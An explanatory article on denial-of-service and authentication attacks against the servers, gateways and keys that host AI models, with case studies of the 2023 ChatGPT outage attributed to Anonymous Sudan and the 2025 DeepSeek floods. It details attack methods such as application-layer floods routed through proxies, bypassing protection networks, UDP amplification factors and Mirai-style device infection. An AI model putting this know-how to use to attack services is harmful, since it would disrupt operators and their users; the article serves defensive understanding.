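# Denial-of-service and authentication attacks on the infrastructure that hosts AI models, APIs and training data

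## How an AI service is hosted and where it can be attacked

A denial-of-service attack makes a computer service unavailable to its users, usually by giving it more work than it can handle. An authentication attack gains access to a service without permission, either by using a stolen password or key or because the operator never set up a check on who may use it. Both kinds of attack are much older than today's AI systems, but they work against them because a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, runs on the same sorts of servers, networks and databases as an online shop.

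People access an AI model in one of two ways. A company such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, may keep the model on machines it controls and sell access over the internet. Other organisations download a model that its developer has released and run it on their own or rented hardware, which also makes them responsible for securing it.

### One prompt, there and back

Suppose a travel agency uses a program to get a two-line summary of each customer email from a hosted model. The program combines the email and the instruction to summarize it into a prompt. It then sends the prompt to the provider's API (application programming interface), the set of requests the provider accepts from other people's software.

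The prompt first reaches the network edge, the outermost machines, which accept connections from the whole internet. Sometimes a company other than the model's owner runs these machines. Cloudflare, whose worldwide network receives traffic for other companies' sites, decrypts incoming traffic for OpenAI's US and European regional addresses. The customer's email is therefore readable on Cloudflare's equipment before it reaches a model.

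Every request then passes through the API gateway, a server that rejects requests that break its rules. LiteLLM's *Error Reference*, part of the manual for one such gateway, lists the checks: whether the sender is known and may use the requested model, whether any budget is left, whether the request is well formed and of a permitted size, and whether the system has room for more work. Operators can also set a rate limit here, which caps how many requests one user can make, or how much computation they can use, in a given time.

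For the first check, the agency's program sends an API key, a long string of characters that the provider issued to the agency, along with the prompt. If something is wrong, the program gets back a numbered error. The numbers in OpenAI's *Error codes* roughly correspond to the stages a request passes through. A wrong or cancelled key produces a 401. A request from a country that OpenAI does not serve produces a 403, and a customer who sends too much too quickly, or has run out of money, gets a 429. A 503 means the key was fine but the servers are overloaded.

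After a service accepts a prompt, it must send it to a machine that runs the model. Kubernetes' *Introducing Gateway API Inference Extension* (2025) describes how this works in Kubernetes, open-source software for running programs across a large group of computers. The gateway consults a routing component, which compares the queues and memory use of the available model servers and picks one. *SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined two clusters of Bailian, Alibaba's model-hosting platform, during two peak hours in May 2026. For each copy of the model, one cluster received an average of 43 requests per minute and the other received 48.

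The inference server is the software that loads a trained model and uses it to answer requests, usually on graphics processors (GPUs). It first reads the prompt, a step called prefill, and then writes the answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time, running the model again for each new token. Many requests share a GPU in a batch. *Asymptotic Optimality of cμ-Rule for LLM Inference Scheduling under Memory Constraint* (2026) models a system in which a scheduler can remove finished requests from the batch and add waiting ones after every step, while each running request holds some of the GPU's memory until it ends.

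The service sends the summary back to the agency and keeps a record. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may include prompts and answers, though customers can apply for an exemption. Wang and colleagues explain that when an agent (a program in which a model works through a task in many steps) calls a model, each request resends the whole history of the session. A single log entry from late in the session could therefore contain the entire conversation.

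### What stands behind the path

Some of the most valuable machines never handle prompts. One group stores the model's weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone who copies those files has, for most purposes, copied the model. Training data is also kept in storage, along with whatever customers have uploaded. OpenAI keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer has set. It keeps fine-tuning jobs, in which a customer trains a model further on its own examples, until the customer deletes them.

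Cluster software such as Kubernetes starts, stops and connects all these machines. The connections among them tend to be far less protected than the public-facing ones. According to *Security*, a guide for the popular open-source inference server vLLM, all traffic between machines in a vLLM cluster is insecure by default. The underlying communication component sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere without checking them, partly for speed. The guide recommends putting the machines on an isolated network, and the cluster's security depends on that isolation.

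An operator's system often depends on a model hub, a third-party site where people publish and download models, datasets and small applications. The best known is Hugging Face. For example, Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication*, instructions for a commercial inference server, lists a Hugging Face access token as a prerequisite for starting the software. This token is a credential much like an API key and is unrelated to the tokens of text described above. A company that has never published a model may therefore still keep a hub access token on its servers.

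Organisations that host their own models usually run several other programs around the inference server. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, sort this software into inference engines, serving frameworks that route requests, user interfaces, and developer tools. Some of these programs accept commands over the network to load, copy or delete a model, as well as to query it.

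### Floods of traffic

Denial of service includes delays to time-critical work as well as complete stops, according to the definition that PreventionWeb's *Denial of Service* takes from NIST, the US standards agency. The travel agency therefore suffers a denial of service if its program gives up waiting for summaries that would have arrived ten minutes later. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines send traffic at once. For example, thousands of home cameras might all call the provider's gateway, so that the agency's prompt cannot get through. If one operator has infected those cameras and controls them all, they form a botnet. Botnet owners also rent out their botnets, according to *Understanding Denial-of-Service Attacks* by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, so someone with little skill can launch an attack.

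CISA's fuller guide, *Understanding and Responding to Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2024), distinguishes three techniques, which hit different points on a prompt's path. Volumetric attacks send enough traffic to fill the network links at the edge. Protocol attacks abuse the rules by which computers connect, for instance by opening connections and never completing them, which ties up the machines that track connections. Application-layer attacks send requests that look valid and that the server must work to process. If such a request lacks a working key, the gateway to a paid API should reject it with little work, but a request with one, or one sent through a free account, can reach a GPU. Attackers also combine the three techniques.

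Outsiders find it hard to tell a denial-of-service attack from an ordinary outage. CISA warns that the symptoms resemble technical faults or maintenance. OpenAI lists a surge in demand, maintenance and an unexpected incident among the possible causes of its 503 error, and the customer sees the same message in every case. Showing that a flood of traffic caused an outage requires the operator's traffic records, or at least a statement from the operator.

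### Keys and permissions

Authentication means checking who or what is making a request; the gateway does this by comparing the travel agency's key with those the provider has issued. Authorisation means deciding what an identified requester may do, such as whether the agency's key allows it to use the newest model or only a cheaper one. OpenAI's *API Overview*, for example, distinguishes standard keys, which are used to send prompts, from Admin keys, which are used to manage users, projects and other keys. Both pass authentication, but an Admin key would be much more useful to a thief.

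Real systems do not always separate authentication from authorization. LiteLLM returns a 401 when authentication fails and a 403 when a permission is missing, but OpenAI can return a 401 either for a bad key or for a valid key that lacks the right permission.

An API key is a bearer credential, meaning it works for whoever holds it. If a developer leaves the agency's key inside a phone app, anyone who extracts it can send prompts as the agency and at its expense. Stored credentials such as this key are called secrets, and the systems that handle a prompt use many others, such as the password the gateway uses to access its log database.

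The standard precaution is least privilege, which means giving each credential only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. For the travel agency, that would be a key that can call one model, from the agency's own servers, up to a fixed monthly sum, until the end of the season. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* describes how to set nearly all of these limits. Customers can restrict a key's permissions, give it an expiry date, cap its spending, and list the network addresses from which requests may come, so that even a valid key fails from any other address. They can also replace stored keys with short-lived access tokens. Cancelling a leaked key takes effect within seconds.

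All of these measures depend on the customer setting them up, and some have drawbacks. Spending alerts alone don't stop a thief. A hard spending cap largely does, although a little overspending is still possible, but it can also block the owner's legitimate requests.

An API key check can also protect less than the operator assumes. vLLM has a setting that requires a key, but according to its guide, operators should not rely on this setting alone because it protects only some of the server's functions. Others work without a key, including one that runs the model, one that pauses it and one that updates its weights. vLLM recommends putting a proxy in front of the server that passes on only the kinds of request the operator has listed.

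### Three kinds of harm

Security specialists classify the damage from an attack as a loss of availability, confidentiality or integrity. A victim loses availability when the service stops, confidentiality when an attacker reads or copies data or models, and integrity when an attacker changes them. Nearly every machine in the system is vulnerable to all three, though in different forms.

| Part of the system | The service stops | Somebody reads or copies | Somebody makes changes |
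|---|---|---|---|
| Network edge | A flood fills the links | An intruder reads decrypted prompts | An intruder alters answers on their way back |
| API gateway | No request gets past the checks | Customers' keys leak | An intruder lifts limits or grants permissions |
| Inference server | Long or numerous requests occupy the GPUs | An intruder copies the loaded model | An intruder swaps the weights |
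| Logs and databases | Programs that need the records fail | Prompts and answers leak | An intruder erases traces |
| Storage for weights and training data | New servers cannot load the model | The model or the dataset leaks | An intruder plants bad training examples |
| Cluster software | An intruder shuts machines down | An intruder collects the secrets of many programs | An intruder installs other software |
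| Model hub | Downloads fail | Private models leak | Developers download a doctored model |

A flood mostly affects availability, the first column of the table. The trade publication TechTarget says a DDoS attack is unlikely to affect confidentiality or integrity but may be cover for something worse, and CISA warns that attackers use floods to draw attention away from a second target. An authentication failure can lead to any of the effects in the table. For example, an attacker can use the unprotected functions of a vLLM server to stop the service, change the model or use it for free.

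The three also differ in how soon anyone notices them. Customers report an outage within minutes. Theft can go unnoticed for longer because copying a file leaves the original in place. Tampering can too, because a model with altered weights keeps answering, perhaps wrongly only on the subjects the intruder targeted.

### Where an AI service differs from a website

Most website requests are short, but requests to a language model often run for a long time and use a lot of resources, which Kubernetes gives as its reason for building separate routing for them. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, measured how long tasks took on a commercial AI-agent platform with more than 10,000 GPUs. Tasks with a single request took a median of 4.0 seconds, but the slowest 1% took at least 138 seconds. Tasks that chained several requests took a median of 17.6 seconds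 in total, and the slowest 1% took nearly ten minutes or more. In the coding agent that *Scepsy* (2026) measured, a single call to the main model took between 1 and 91 seconds. OpenAI says its reasoning models can need several minutes for a hard problem.

A short chat should finish sooner than an agent's request, because agents send very long prompts (the median on Zheng's platform was about 70,000 tokens). A request that lasts 138 seconds shares the GPU with other requests in its batch, but it keeps its place in the batch the whole time. An attacker who can submit slow requests therefore needs fewer of them to crowd out everyone else.

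A plain cap on the number of requests is a rather poor defence, because one request may take hundreds of times as much computation as the next. By default, vLLM allows a single request to generate up to 16,384 separate answers, though its developers suggest that operators of public services lower the limit to something like 64 or 128. Heavy use doesn't prove bad intent either. Zheng and colleagues found that 5% of sessions produced 56% of all requests, so an operator who cut off the heaviest users would lose some very good customers.

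The other difference is that a thief can use a stolen API key for computing power straight away. A stolen password to an ordinary website usually opens one person's account, and the thief then has to find something in it worth taking. With an API key, the thief can run their own prompts or sell access to others, and the owner gets the bill. OpenRouter, which sells access to many providers' models through one API, warns that a leaked key without a credit limit can use up an entire balance, including any automatic top-ups. The owner may also lose the service. OpenAI applies its rate limits to a whole organisation, not to each user, so the thief's requests would count against the travel agency's allowance, and the agency might first learn of the theft from a 429 error on a customer's email.

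## The ChatGPT outage of November 2023

On 8 November 2023, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API failed for about an hour and a half, then intermittently until the following afternoon. OpenAI later suspected a DDoS attack. A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility, and in October 2024 US prosecutors announced charges against two Sudanese brothers accused of running the group.

### Three days of errors

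The problems began on the evening of 7 November, a day after OpenAI announced a set of new products. Press reports give different times for later events, partly because they use different time zones, so the table shows both OpenAI's Pacific times and UTC. The morning entries come from IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2023), a copy kept by a service that monitors other companies' status pages. The later entries come from OpenAI's *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023).

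| Pacific time | UTC | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Nov, 05:42 | 8 Nov, 13:42 | Errors begin across all services |
| 8 Nov, 07:16 | 8 Nov, 15:16 | Errors end |
| 8 Nov, 07:46 | 8 Nov, 15:46 | OpenAI announces that the outage is over |
| 8 Nov, 12:03 | 8 Nov, 20:03 | OpenAI starts investigating new problems |
| 8 Nov, 12:41 | 8 Nov, 20:41 | OpenAI reports a fix |
| 8 Nov, 17:23 | 9 Nov, 01:23 | OpenAI reports that outages are continuing |
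| 8 Nov, 19:49 | 9 Nov, 03:49 | OpenAI mentions a DDoS attack for the first time |
| 9 Nov, 13:21 | 9 Nov, 21:21 | OpenAI closes the incident |

News outlets also disagreed about how long the morning outage lasted. It lasted 94 minutes according to OpenAI's times. Engadget's *ChatGPT was down for more than 90 minutes* put it at around two hours, ending at about 10:50 Eastern time. OpenAI had announced the end of the outage four minutes earlier, so Engadget probably counted up to the announcement. The second incident stayed open for just over 25 hours, but OpenAI described "periodic outages" rather than one continuous failure.

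OpenAI's customers also had outages. Forethought's *OpenAI service down that partially impacts certain services* (2023) lists what broke in the company's customer-service software during the 94-minute outage. People who typed a question into its chat widget got a connection error. One version of its email product stopped sending replies, while another kept working normally.

### Popularity or an attack

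OpenAI first blamed the outage on high demand. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said use of the new features was far above what the company had expected. According to The Decoder's *DDoS attack hits ChatGPT and OpenAI's API* (2023), OpenAI was staggering the release of these features and expected more instability in the short term.

This was a reasonable guess, since ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users. The Stack recalled that OpenAI's engineers had once made the opposite mistake, when they took the surge of users at ChatGPT's launch for a DDoS attack. Rival chatbots also had trouble on 8 November, perhaps because people turned to them when ChatGPT failed. PYMNTS mentioned problems at Anthropic's Claude 2, and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Resolves Periodic ChatGPT And API Outages Caused By DDoS Attacks* (2023) mentioned an outage at Google's Bard.

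That evening OpenAI changed its account and cautiously blamed "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". The company did not name an attacker, give the volume of traffic or identify which functions the traffic had hit. The statement covered only the incident that had begun at 12:03. OpenAI wrote that it had found and fixed a problem in the 94-minute outage, but it never gave the cause.

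Journalists mostly conflated the two. SecurityWeek's *Major ChatGPT Outage Caused by DDoS Attack* took OpenAI's statement to explain the whole episode, which may well be right, though OpenAI did not claim that. Altman may also have been partly right, because a service already busy with new customers has less spare capacity, so a smaller flood can overwhelm it.

### How an application-layer flood works

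Anonymous Sudan typically used application-layer (Layer 7) floods. According to Krebs on Security (2024), the group usually targeted API endpoints, the addresses where a service accepts particular kinds of request. OpenAI gave no details of the November traffic, but these floods work in much the same way against any online service.

The attacker floods the server with requests that anyone can make and that take some computation to handle, such as searches or logins. A login page has to process each attempt before it can identify the user. Each request completes its connection properly, has the right format and asks for something the site offers, so a filter that looks for malformed traffic doesn't catch it. The attack has to be detected from the number of requests rather than the content of any one.

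Sending a request takes very little computing power. It can be a few hundred bytes of text, and the attacker's program can ignore the reply. The server has to decrypt the request, look up the user's session, query a database and build an answer. If that takes a twentieth of a second of processor time, 10,000 requests per second would keep 500 processor cores busy without serving any real customers. Requests pile up in a queue, real users give up waiting, and many of them press reload, which makes the queue longer.

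The figure of 10,000 comes from Anonymous Sudan itself. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) quotes a post from 12 November 2023 in which the group offered, for $5,000, a way to bypass Cloudflare's protection that could supposedly take down a website at that rate. The group was selling a service, so it had reason to exaggerate. Amazon, which helped with the investigation, describes DDoS attacks in general as millions of requests per second.

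If a flood of traffic takes down a chatbot's login servers, users will see errors even if the models are still working. Search Engine Journal reported that some people who had logged out of ChatGPT could not log back in. An overloaded login system would explain that, whether the load came from attackers or from new customers.

Blocking the addresses that send the most requests works if there are only a few of them. An attacker who spreads 10,000 requests per second over 20,000 addresses sends one request from each every two seconds, a lower rate than an ordinary browser produces while it loads a page. When the operator blocks some of those addresses, the attacker switches to others. Blocking whole ranges of addresses also shuts out real customers, especially in offices and on mobile networks, where many people share one address.

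Many sites put a protection company's network in front of their servers to filter such traffic. This fails if the attacker learns the server's address and sends requests to it directly. Prosecutors quote a message from May 2023 in which one of the accused brothers offered to pay for the "backend" of an Israeli alert site. Operators can prevent such direct requests from getting through by making the server refuse any connection that does not come from the protection company's network.

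### A botnet without infected devices

The group sold its attack tool under several names, including Godzilla Botnet, Skynet and InfraShutdown. The tool used rented cloud servers rather than hacked devices, so it was not a botnet in the usual sense. A control server passed instructions to the rented servers, which sent the attack traffic through open proxies, third-party machines that forward traffic for anyone. Many of these proxies were ordinary web servers that their owners had misconfigured.

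In *Affidavit*, a sworn statement of March 2024, FBI agent Elliott Peterson explained that victims could often see only the proxies. Amazon employees worked out how the system operated by examining attacks on Amazon's cloud customers. Renting also gave the group fast connections without having to infect thousands of cameras and routers. The security firm CrowdStrike, which also assisted the investigation, found it remarkable that two people had disrupted major online services with so little time and money.

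The design was vulnerable because everything depended on a control server. Investigators obtained the server's contents, including source code and logs. In March 2024 the US government seized the group's servers, and CrowdStrike has observed no activity from the group since then.

Peterson found in those records that people had used the tool to launch more than 35,000 attacks in about a year. He had bought access undercover for $600 in bitcoin, and his own test attacks appeared in the database, which gave him good reason to trust it. The total covers attacks by all of the tool's more than 100 users, including paying customers, whether or not the target went offline.

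The group sold access cheaply. On 11 November 2023, three days after the ChatGPT outage, it advertised prices of $100 for a day, $600 for a week and $1,700 for a month. By March 2024 it was charging $150 a day for up to 100 attacks and $30 for a trial. It also offered to shut down internet providers in chosen countries for $500 an hour. According to Krebs on Security, the FBI regarded the attacks on famous targets as, in effect, advertisements for this business. Extortion was another possible source of income. In June 2023 the group demanded $1 million from Microsoft to stop an attack.

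### Who attacked OpenAI

The indictment, which the Justice Department unsealed on 16 October 2024, names Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer, then 22, and Alaa Salah Yusuuf Omer, then 27. Prosecutors allege that Ahmed directed attacks and posted about them on Telegram, while Alaa wrote code that let the group's servers communicate. Three other unnamed people allegedly took part, including one who developed the Skynet software.

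Prosecutors list 145 acts in support of the conspiracy charge, and four concern OpenAI. They allege that Ahmed or an accomplice attacked OpenAI's servers from 7 to 8 November, causing "significant disruption" to ChatGPT. The 94-minute outage fell within those dates, but OpenAI never publicly linked it to an attack. The other three acts are Telegram posts from 8 November. In one, the group declared ChatGPT "completely dead now worldwide", and in another it promised to force OpenAI to admit that it was under a DDoS attack. Prosecutors also allege that two months later the group attacked the API of xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot.

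The posts are weak evidence on their own. Anonymous Sudan usually backed its claims with reports from Check Host, a site that tests whether an online service is reachable. These reports can show that a site is down, but not why. In March 2024 the group posted a screenshot of a Facebook outage, and Peterson later heard through a third party that the cause was internal.

The server records are much stronger evidence. Peterson matched many of the group's claims to attacks launched from the tool's administrator account, but he does not say whether the OpenAI attack was one of them. He describes interviews with staff at Microsoft and PayPal about the attacks on their companies, but none with OpenAI staff. Still, he states outright that Anonymous Sudan attacked OpenAI and caused intermittent outages, and the prosecutors trace the attack to the group's server. The attribution is therefore likely,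 though there is less public evidence for it than for the attacks on Microsoft.

The group told its followers that it had chosen OpenAI partly because the company was American and partly because of its alleged cooperation with Israel. Peterson adds that the group threatened more attacks unless OpenAI changed how its chatbot behaved and dismissed its head of research. CrowdStrike thinks the group mainly wanted attention.

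### The Russian theory

At the time, many observers thought the group was Russian. SecurityWeek wrote that it had no apparent ties to Sudan and seemed to be linked to Russian hackers. *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, called the attack "apparently tied to the Kremlin". There were grounds for suspicion, since Anonymous Sudan had joined a pro-Russian campaign soon after emerging, often posted in Russian, and claimed an affiliation with Killnet, a pro-Russian hacking group.

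Peterson concluded instead that people based in Sudan led the group. In March 2024 he interviewed Ahmed, who admitted to being the seller from whom the FBI had bought access and to helping run both the tool and the group. Earlier he had interviewed a sibling of Ahmed's, who said he had written some of the tool's code. About an hour into that interview, the group announced on Telegram that an attack on the United Arab Emirates had begun. The sibling contacted Ahmed by phone and then told Peterson that the attack had stopped, and the announcement disappeared. Peterson had not confirmed that the attack was real, but he took the episode as further evidence that Ahmed controlled the group's tool and Telegram channel.

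CrowdStrike called the indictment strong evidence against the idea that a government was behind the group. Neither CrowdStrike nor Peterson ruled out all Russian involvement. Peterson wrote that Anonymous Sudan sometimes seemed to coordinate with Killnet. That is compatible with two brothers running Anonymous Sudan from their home in Sudan.

### The prosecution

The brothers had been in custody since March 2024 when the charges became public that October. CyberScoop reported that they were arrested abroad, in an unnamed country, and the US government would not disclose where it was holding them. Krebs on Security still wrote of what they would face "if extradited". There appears to have been no trial or guilty plea since, so the claims about what they did to OpenAI remain allegations.

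Alaa faces at most five years in prison. Ahmed could receive a life sentence, because prosecutors accuse him of trying to cause serious injury or death with a denial-of-service attack in February 2024 that forced Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, to send emergency patients elsewhere. He also faces separate counts involving Microsoft and the video game company Riot Games. The conspiracy charge lists OpenAI as only one of many targets, so a jury could convict both men without deciding who attacked ChatGPT.

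## DeepSeek in January 2025: floods of traffic and an open database

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost far less to train. Within a week, DeepSeek's app had replaced ChatGPT at the top of Apple's free app chart. By then the chatbot and API were failing repeatedly. DeepSeek blamed "large-scale malicious attacks", but it had also gained a huge number of new users, as OpenAI had before its 2023 outage. In the same week, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a DeepSeek database containing users' chats.

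### The first floods

Chinese security firms supplied most of the details about the attacks. One of them, Qi An Xin's XLab, gave its findings to the state-run newspaper Global Times. According to the newspaper's *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025), XLab saw suspected attacks on 3, 4, 6, 7 and 13 January, before R1 came out. Many requests were trying to reach DeepSeek through proxies, so XLab thought these were application-layer floods sent through proxies, the method Anonymous Sudan had used. Web scrapers also use proxies, so some of this traffic may have been scraping.

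A different kind of flood began on 20 January, the day of R1's release. The times come from *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025), a report by NSFOCUS, a Chinese company that sells DDoS protection. One flood hit the chatbot's address at 23:21 China time that day, and another hit it at 11:18 on 25 January. They lasted more than an hour on average. Three more hit the API's address, at 15:33 on 25 January, 13:12 on 26 January and 18:09 on 27 January, and lasted 35 minutes on average. NSFOCUS did not publish the volume of traffic in any of them.

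The accounts differ slightly on the order of the attacks. *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (Global Times, 2025), published a day after the first article, quotes an XLab expert as saying that they began with the second kind of flood. The first article's order is probably right, since 360, a third Chinese firm, also saw mild application-layer floods first and the other kind from 20 January, as 郭 and 马 report in *多位网络安全专家接受《环球时报》专访*, in the newspaper's Chinese edition.

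### How a small query becomes a large flood

The five floods that NSFOCUS timed used reflection and amplification. In this kind of attack, the attacker sends small queries to third-party servers with the victim's address as the return address. The servers then send their much larger replies to the victim.

This works with services that use UDP (User Datagram Protocol), one of the two main ways of sending data over the internet. With the other, TCP, two computers exchange short messages before either sends any real data. An attacker who forges a return address can't complete that exchange because they never receive the other computer's message. UDP has no such step, so a server replies to whatever address is on the query.

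An attacker could flood DeepSeek's API by sending short queries to thousands of servers that tell other computers the time, with the API's address as the return address. Each server would send DeepSeek a reply hundreds of times as long as the query. The attacker would repeat this many times a second. None of the servers would be infected, and their owners may not notice anything.

The floods against DeepSeek used four services:

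- NTP, which computers use to set their clocks
- SSDP, which home devices use to find each other on a network
- CLDAP, which programs use to look things up in an organisation's directory
- Memcached, which keeps frequently needed data in a server's memory

CISA's *UDP-Based Amplification Attacks* gives each service an amplification factor, the number of bytes of content in the reply divided by the number in the query. The table applies these factors to forged queries sent at 10 megabits per second, a rate many home connections can reach.

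| Service | Amplification factor | Traffic sent to the victim |
|---|---|---|
| SSDP | 30.8 | 308 megabits per second |
| CLDAP | 56 to 70 | 560 to 700 megabits per second |
| NTP | 556.9 | about 5.6 gigabits per second |
| Memcached | 10,000 to 51,000 | 100 to 510 gigabits per second |

For NTP, the sum is 10 × 556.9 = 5,569 megabits per second, enough to fill a one-gigabit connection more than five times over.

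Real attacks tend to fall short of these figures. The factor leaves out the addressing data that every packet carries, which takes up a much larger share of a tiny query than of a long reply. The third-party servers also have limited bandwidth, so reaching 510 gigabits per second would take at least 51 Memcached servers with ten-gigabit connections, all sending at full speed.

The factors also vary from server to server. CERT/CC, a US centre that publishes warnings about software flaws, puts the upper limit for NTP at 5,500, which would turn the same 10 megabits into 55 gigabits. These weaknesses have lasted a long time. CISA first published its list in 2014, and *DDoS Attack Vectors*, a more recent list from NETSCOUT, which sells DDoS protection, gives the same factors for NTP and SSDP.

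Reflection floods can be enormous, but XLab considers them fairly easy to filter. An API server doesn't need thousands of unrequested time readings, so discarding them all doesn't block any customers. An internet provider or protection company has to discard them before they reach the server's connection, because they would fill it. CISA asks internet providers to block packets that leave their networks with forged return addresses. If every provider did so, reflection attacks would largely stop.

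### The night of 27 January

DeepSeek's services failed several times on 26 and 27 January. The table lists the company's reports alongside the attacks that the three security firms recorded. IsDown's *Outage in DeepSeek* (2025) and three similar pages preserve the company's reports up to the evening of 27 January, and later reports come from DeepSeek's status log (2025). Times are in China time, 13 hours ahead of New York.

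| China time | Attacks recorded by security firms | Problems reported by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| 26 Jan, 13:12 | Reflection flood against the API | |
| 26 Jan, 22:59–23:39 | | Chatbot and API unavailable |
| 27 Jan, about 10:20–14:21 | | API unavailable |
| 27 Jan, around midday | Application-layer floods increase sharply | |
| 27 Jan, about 14:40–16:43 | | Chatbot and API unavailable |
| 27 Jan, 18:09 | Reflection flood against the API | |
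| 27 Jan, 20:16–21:32 | | Users cannot log in or sign up |
| 27 Jan, 21:33 | | Chatbot and API perform poorly; DeepSeek closes this incident on 8 Feb |
| 28 Jan, 00:19 | | DeepSeek blames attacks and limits registrations |
| 28 Jan, 03:00–04:00 | Application-layer floods peak; password guessing begins | |
| 28 Jan, 13:12 and 15:01 | Reflection floods against the website, API and chatbot | |
| 30 Jan, 01:00 and 02:00 | Two botnets attack | |

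DeepSeek wrote in its English notice about the attacks that it was "temporarily limiting registrations", but in the Chinese version it wrote only that registration might be busy and that people should try again. For a time, people could sign up by phone only with a Chinese (+86) number. Existing users could still log in.

PA's *DeepSeek reopens new user sign-ups despite ongoing security concerns* reported that Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, thought closing registration was the most logical defence, because attackers without a valid account can't send requests that use a lot of computing power. This reasoning holds for floods of prompts but not for reflection attacks, which need no account, and attackers who already had accounts could keep using them. Closing registration also slows the arrival of ordinary users, so DeepSeek would have had reason to do it even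 without an attack.

A few hours later, XLab began to see a large number of brute-force attempts, in which a program tries one password after another until one works. XLab did not report that any succeeded. All the attempts came from US addresses, but half of those addresses were exits of virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a customer's traffic seem to come from somewhere else. XLab suggested that the VPN use might be connected with DeepSeek's restrictions on foreign phone numbers.

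DeepSeek also moved its services to a new IP address in the early hours of 28 January. Real users would hardly notice such a move, because their devices look up the current address from the site's name. A flood aimed at the old address would miss the services until the attacker looked up the new one. NSFOCUS recorded floods against the new address that afternoon and took them as a sign of a highly professional team. The evidence seems too weak for that conclusion, since looking up an address is trivial and the attackers had most of the morning to do it.

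### Botnets made of cameras and routers

Early on 30 January, XLab saw the botnets HailBot and RapperBot join the attack, under orders from 16 control servers. XLab counted more than 100 times as many attack orders as on 28 January, but that count doesn't measure traffic, so the floods may not have grown as much. According to 360, the surge forced DeepSeek to add another address.

Both botnets descend from Mirai, a program that began infecting home devices in 2016. *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek*, by another Chinese security firm, Antiy, explains how it spreads. An infected device scans the internet for others that accept remote logins, such as cameras, video recorders and routers. It tries common factory-set passwords, which many owners never change, or exploits a known flaw in old software. Once it gets in, it installs a copy of the program on the new device,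 which contacts a control server for orders and starts scanning too. An infected camera still works normally, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything.

The three Americans who wrote Mirai ran a company that claimed to offer DDoS protection while they used the botnet for attacks and extortion. In 2018 a court in Alaska sentenced them to five years of probation, community service and $127,000 in compensation. By then other people had adapted the program, whose source code had leaked in September 2016. HailBot is named after the words "hail china mainland", which it displays when it runs, and RapperBot after a link to a rap video in early versions.

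XLab's *Botnets Never Die* reports that RapperBot could look for its control servers under 32 domain names, some of them unregistered. In April 2024, XLab registered several of the unregistered names and counted the IP addresses of the devices that contacted them. The count peaked at more than 50,000 addresses in one month in 2025. This is only a rough guide to the number of devices, because several can share one address and a home connection's address can change.

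### The charges over RapperBot

On 19 August 2025, US prosecutors charged Ethan Foltz, a 22-year-old from Oregon, with aiding and abetting computer intrusions by running RapperBot. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska, said in *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet* that the botnet used roughly 65,000 to 95,000 devices and that its attacks commonly measured two to three terabits (2,000 to 3,000 gigabits) per second. That works out to roughly 20 to 50 megabits per second from each device. Investigators searched Foltz's home on 6 August and took over the botnet, and their industry partners have reported no RapperBot attacks since. Lookout Eugene-Springfield reported that Foltz agreed in August 2026 to plead guilty and faces up to ten years in prison.

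Elliott Peterson, who had earlier investigated Anonymous Sudan for the FBI, wrote the criminal complaint. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), Foltz admitted to building and operating the botnet and to splitting the profits with a partner known only by an online name. They rented it to customers, most of whom could attack for no more than 60 seconds at a time, which helped keep the business out of the news. The most lucrative customers extorted money from online businesses, including gambling companies in China.

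None of this identifies the person who ordered the attack on DeepSeek. The Justice Department did not disclose specific victims, according to CBS News' *Oregon man accused of operating powerful "Rapper Bot" blamed for massive cyberattacks*. Records of the attack may no longer exist, because Foltz admitted wiping the attack logs about once a week. The surviving data covers more than 370,000 attacks on 18,000 victims but begins in April 2025. The evidence that RapperBot attacked DeepSeek still comes from the Chinese security firms.

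### Attackers or new users

Several outside experts were unsure that an attack had caused the outages. Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security firm ImmuniWeb, said DeepSeek might have been unable to handle its legitimate traffic and presented the failure as a cyberattack (Snider, 2025, *China's DeepSeek Suspects Cyberattack as Chatbot Prompts Security Concerns*). In TechTarget's *DeepSeek claims 'malicious attacks' disrupting AI service*, Trend Micro researchers said either a surge in popularity or a DDoS attack could explain the problems. Cloudflare had no specific knowledge of DeepSeek's case.

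These comments date from the first days, before NSFOCUS published its report. The report did not settle the matter, partly because NSFOCUS sells protection against such attacks and did not answer TechTarget's questions. Neither NSFOCUS nor XLab claimed to have seen DeepSeek's own traffic records. They could observe attacks on DeepSeek's addresses from outside, but could not tell how many requests came from real users or which part of the system failed first.

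DeepSeek was short of capacity. On 6 February it stopped letting API customers add credit, which Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* (2025) attributed to limited server resources. DeepSeek did not mention attacks in the notice quoted by Engadget's *DeepSeek limits model access due to overwhelming server demand*. The Japan Times (2025) reported that customers could add credit again after nearly three weeks, but that the company warned resources would remain tight during the day. Popularity, rather than attacks, seems to have caused the shortage, because it followed the working day and continued for weeks after the last reported flood.

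The timing of the earlier outages also makes it less likely that the reflection floods caused them. The three waves averaged 35 minutes, so they lasted 105 minutes in total. Even if the wave on 26 January had lasted nearly all of that time, it would have ended about eight hours before that evening's outage. The wave on 27 January must likewise have ended before 20:00, and the login problems began at 20:16. The API outage that morning started before 360 saw the application-layer floods increase. The security firms may have missed other attacks.

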